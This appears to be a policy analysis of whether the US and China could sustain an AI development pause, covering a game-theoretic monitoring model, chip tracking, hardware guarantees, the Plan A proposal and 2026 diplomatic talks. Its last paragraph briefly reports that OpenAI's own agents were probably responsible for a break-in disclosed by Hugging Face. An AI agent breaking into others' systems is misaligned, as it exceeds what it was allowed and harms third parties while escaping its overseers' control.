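This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance. With monitoring, a country that detects the other's breakout in time can restart its own program. This threat is credible because restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The country that cheated then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

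"In time" means within the response window, which for the leader is the 12 months the follower needs to catch up. A system that takes 31 months on average to detect a breakout has a 32% chance of detecting one within 12 months. Faster detection costs more. In Gan's example, a system that takes D months on average costs each country 27/D. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay for a system that takes less than 18 months on average. At the start of the pause, the monitoring the countries need costs less than they gain by cooperating.

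Deterring a breakout is easier than ensuring that it fails. At a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would require detecting cheating within about five months on average, which would cost far more than either country would pay. The agreement therefore depends on both governments calculating their interests correctly.

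### Why time runs out

Gan assumes that the supply of compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, as both countries build data centers to serve customers. The gap between their models stays the same, but a follower that breaks out later has more chips and catches up sooner. The leader then has less time to respond, so monitoring has to work faster and costs more.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Average detection time needed, in months | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
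|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, and cooperation becomes worth less than that at month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. An agreement that also stopped the growth of compute would keep cooperation worthwhile, but it would limit customers to the existing data centers.

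The countries can also extend the agreement by making cooperation more valuable. If they verifiably do the same amount of safety research, the risk during mutual restraint falls from 10% to 6.8% in Gan's illustration. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for monitoring. The next table shows the last month in which they can sustain cooperation during a planned 36-month pause, under different assumptions.

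| Change to the example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in an open race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never starts |

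With cheaper monitoring, the planned end of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months, because after that point the leader is due to restart before a breakout could succeed.

An agreement between near equals is harder to sustain because each has less time to respond. If both countries had the same amount of compute, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Even then, an agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much. Export controls on chips may make an agreement easier to sustain by keeping the follower's compute low, but they also give the follower a grievance.

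### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence of their real values, and the dates are sensitive to those choices. The risks in the payoff table are also lower than those in Gan's takeoff scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would at first do better to stay paused than to join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't be credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If racing at full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, there is less to gain by cooperating, and the agreement collapses almost at once.

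Gan also assumes that the follower's breakout is decisive once it overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's calibration, however, a leader that did not react to the breakout at all would restart on schedule and still finish first, in month 39.6. The breakout therefore matters only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for example to attack. The leader's breakout is a separate danger, and Gan simply assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond to it. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end in month 12.4.

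Gan leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that nobody had broken, and repeated renewals, which could make an agreement easier to keep. The most important omission may be the harm that inspection does to a country's security, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. If leaked secrets harmed each country as much as the expense of monitoring does, the effect would be like doubling the cost of monitoring, and the agreement would never start.

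### Checking what a rival does with its chips

Koonin doubts that inspectors could verify limits on AI at all. Nuclear programs need enrichment plants and uranium, but anyone can copy an AI model in seconds, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks from the outside like running a weather forecast. He is probably right about models of that size. The largest training runs are easier to find. Most advanced chips are in giant data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, according to *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

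Inspectors could start by counting chips. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and their sales records show where most of them went. *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% could still matter during a pause. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research matches what it could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute, yet it catches up in a year because it learns so much from the leader. But the missing chips would probably belong to many owners, and their number wouldn't grow if inspectors tracked all new production.

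*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the total computation in a training run, which inspectors would check by tracking chips and verifying their use. Inspectors could visit a data center now, but counting its chips wouldn't show what they are being used for. They would need new tools to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work without seeing a company's secrets or its customers' data.

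One such tool would be a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how rival states could trust such a device. Each side might suspect the other of hiding a weakness in the design. They could develop the device together, or fit it with two processors, one from each side, and make it lock if their outputs differed. Both sides would still have to trust the casing that protects the processors.

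Inspectors would also have to guard against tampering in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand. If a cheat had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 compromised, the chance would be about 10%. Sampling therefore works best against cheating on the scale of a large training run. It would help little against theft of a finished model, which might take only one compromised device.

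Whistleblowers could reveal projects that inspectors don't know to look for. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper details of Israel's secret nuclear weapons program. Israel then imprisoned him for 18 years, which shows why a state can't count on its rival's employees to speak up. Intelligence agencies could also search for secret projects, though their methods may be hard to share with an international inspectorate.

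| Method | How ready it is | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales records and some export checks exist | Smuggled chips, secret production, and what known chips are doing |
| Inspecting data centers | Visits are possible now, but checks on chip use need new tools | Hidden sites and disguised training runs |
| Hardware guarantees | Existing parts could support a basic version, but a design that rivals trust needs development | Chips without the device and successful tampering |
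| Whistleblowers | Possible now where the law protects them | Projects whose staff are loyal, frightened or poorly informed |

None of these methods would reliably detect a better algorithm, so limits based on chip counts would have to tighten as training became more efficient.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a complete agreement called Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. According to Gan's summary, they agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both declare their compute, train models only in audited data centers and make their research transparent.

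Each country would regulate its own companies while the other checked that it was doing so. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

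Plan A also tries to make progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the computing capacity the other had added since signing. The rival might control a kill switch, or the countries might put new data centers on foreign soil, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. An attack there would be less likely to start a world war. In Gan's game, this would make cheating less attractive. If a country caught cheating got a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of detection would deter it. But governments would have to accept a device that let a rival disable part of their economy, perhaps by mistake.

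Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, so it would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or some other way to keep the response window open. The technology isn't ready either. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an online summary, puts its development time at one to two years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project concedes in its own assessment that many essential systems don't yet exist.

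Friedman's main criticism is that monitoring can show whether a country has broken its promise but can't give it a reason to keep that promise as leaders, technology and relative power change. He also rejects the claim that Plan A needs no trust, because each side would have to trust the first declarations, the hardware and the inspectors, and trust the other side not to use inspections for spying.

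Koonin expects such an agreement to fail for similar reasons. He compares it to the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements, whose members often missed or revised their targets, and thinks the temptation to defect would grow as AI became more decisive in war. As a rough illustration using Gan's formulas, cooperation would last until about month 11 instead of month 18.9 if control were worth 8 instead of 4. But the climate comparison is limited because nearly every country has to cut emissions, while a pause could begin with two countries that each have a great deal to lose.

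Koonin also thinks doctors, farmers and others who benefit from AI would eventually force any government to abandon a long pause. They could keep using existing models during a pause at the frontier, but better ones would be delayed, and the pause's benefits would be hard to see if no disaster happened.

Some supporters of Plan A think governments should act at home first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August that he may regret writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks a deal would be more likely if the United States had already begun to regulate its own developers well. This is only his judgment, but domestic rules would at least provide inspectors and records that an agreement could use.

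### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not about slowing it down. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*). They didn't set a date for the channel to open or define which incidents would count, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

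Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Common testing methods could help each government understand the other's safety claims, but they wouldn't let either government inspect the other's developers.

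Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). They expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

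The understanding on military decisions resembles the narrow agreements Koonin favors. He suggests limits on autonomous weapons, AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on nuclear command systems. States give up few civilian benefits by accepting such limits. But an unwritten promise about who makes a military decision is very hard to check.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. McGuire thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

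Even the incident channel depends on domestic oversight. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. The United States has no such federal requirement yet. In July, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Washington might have learned the cause too late to give Beijing a useful warning.
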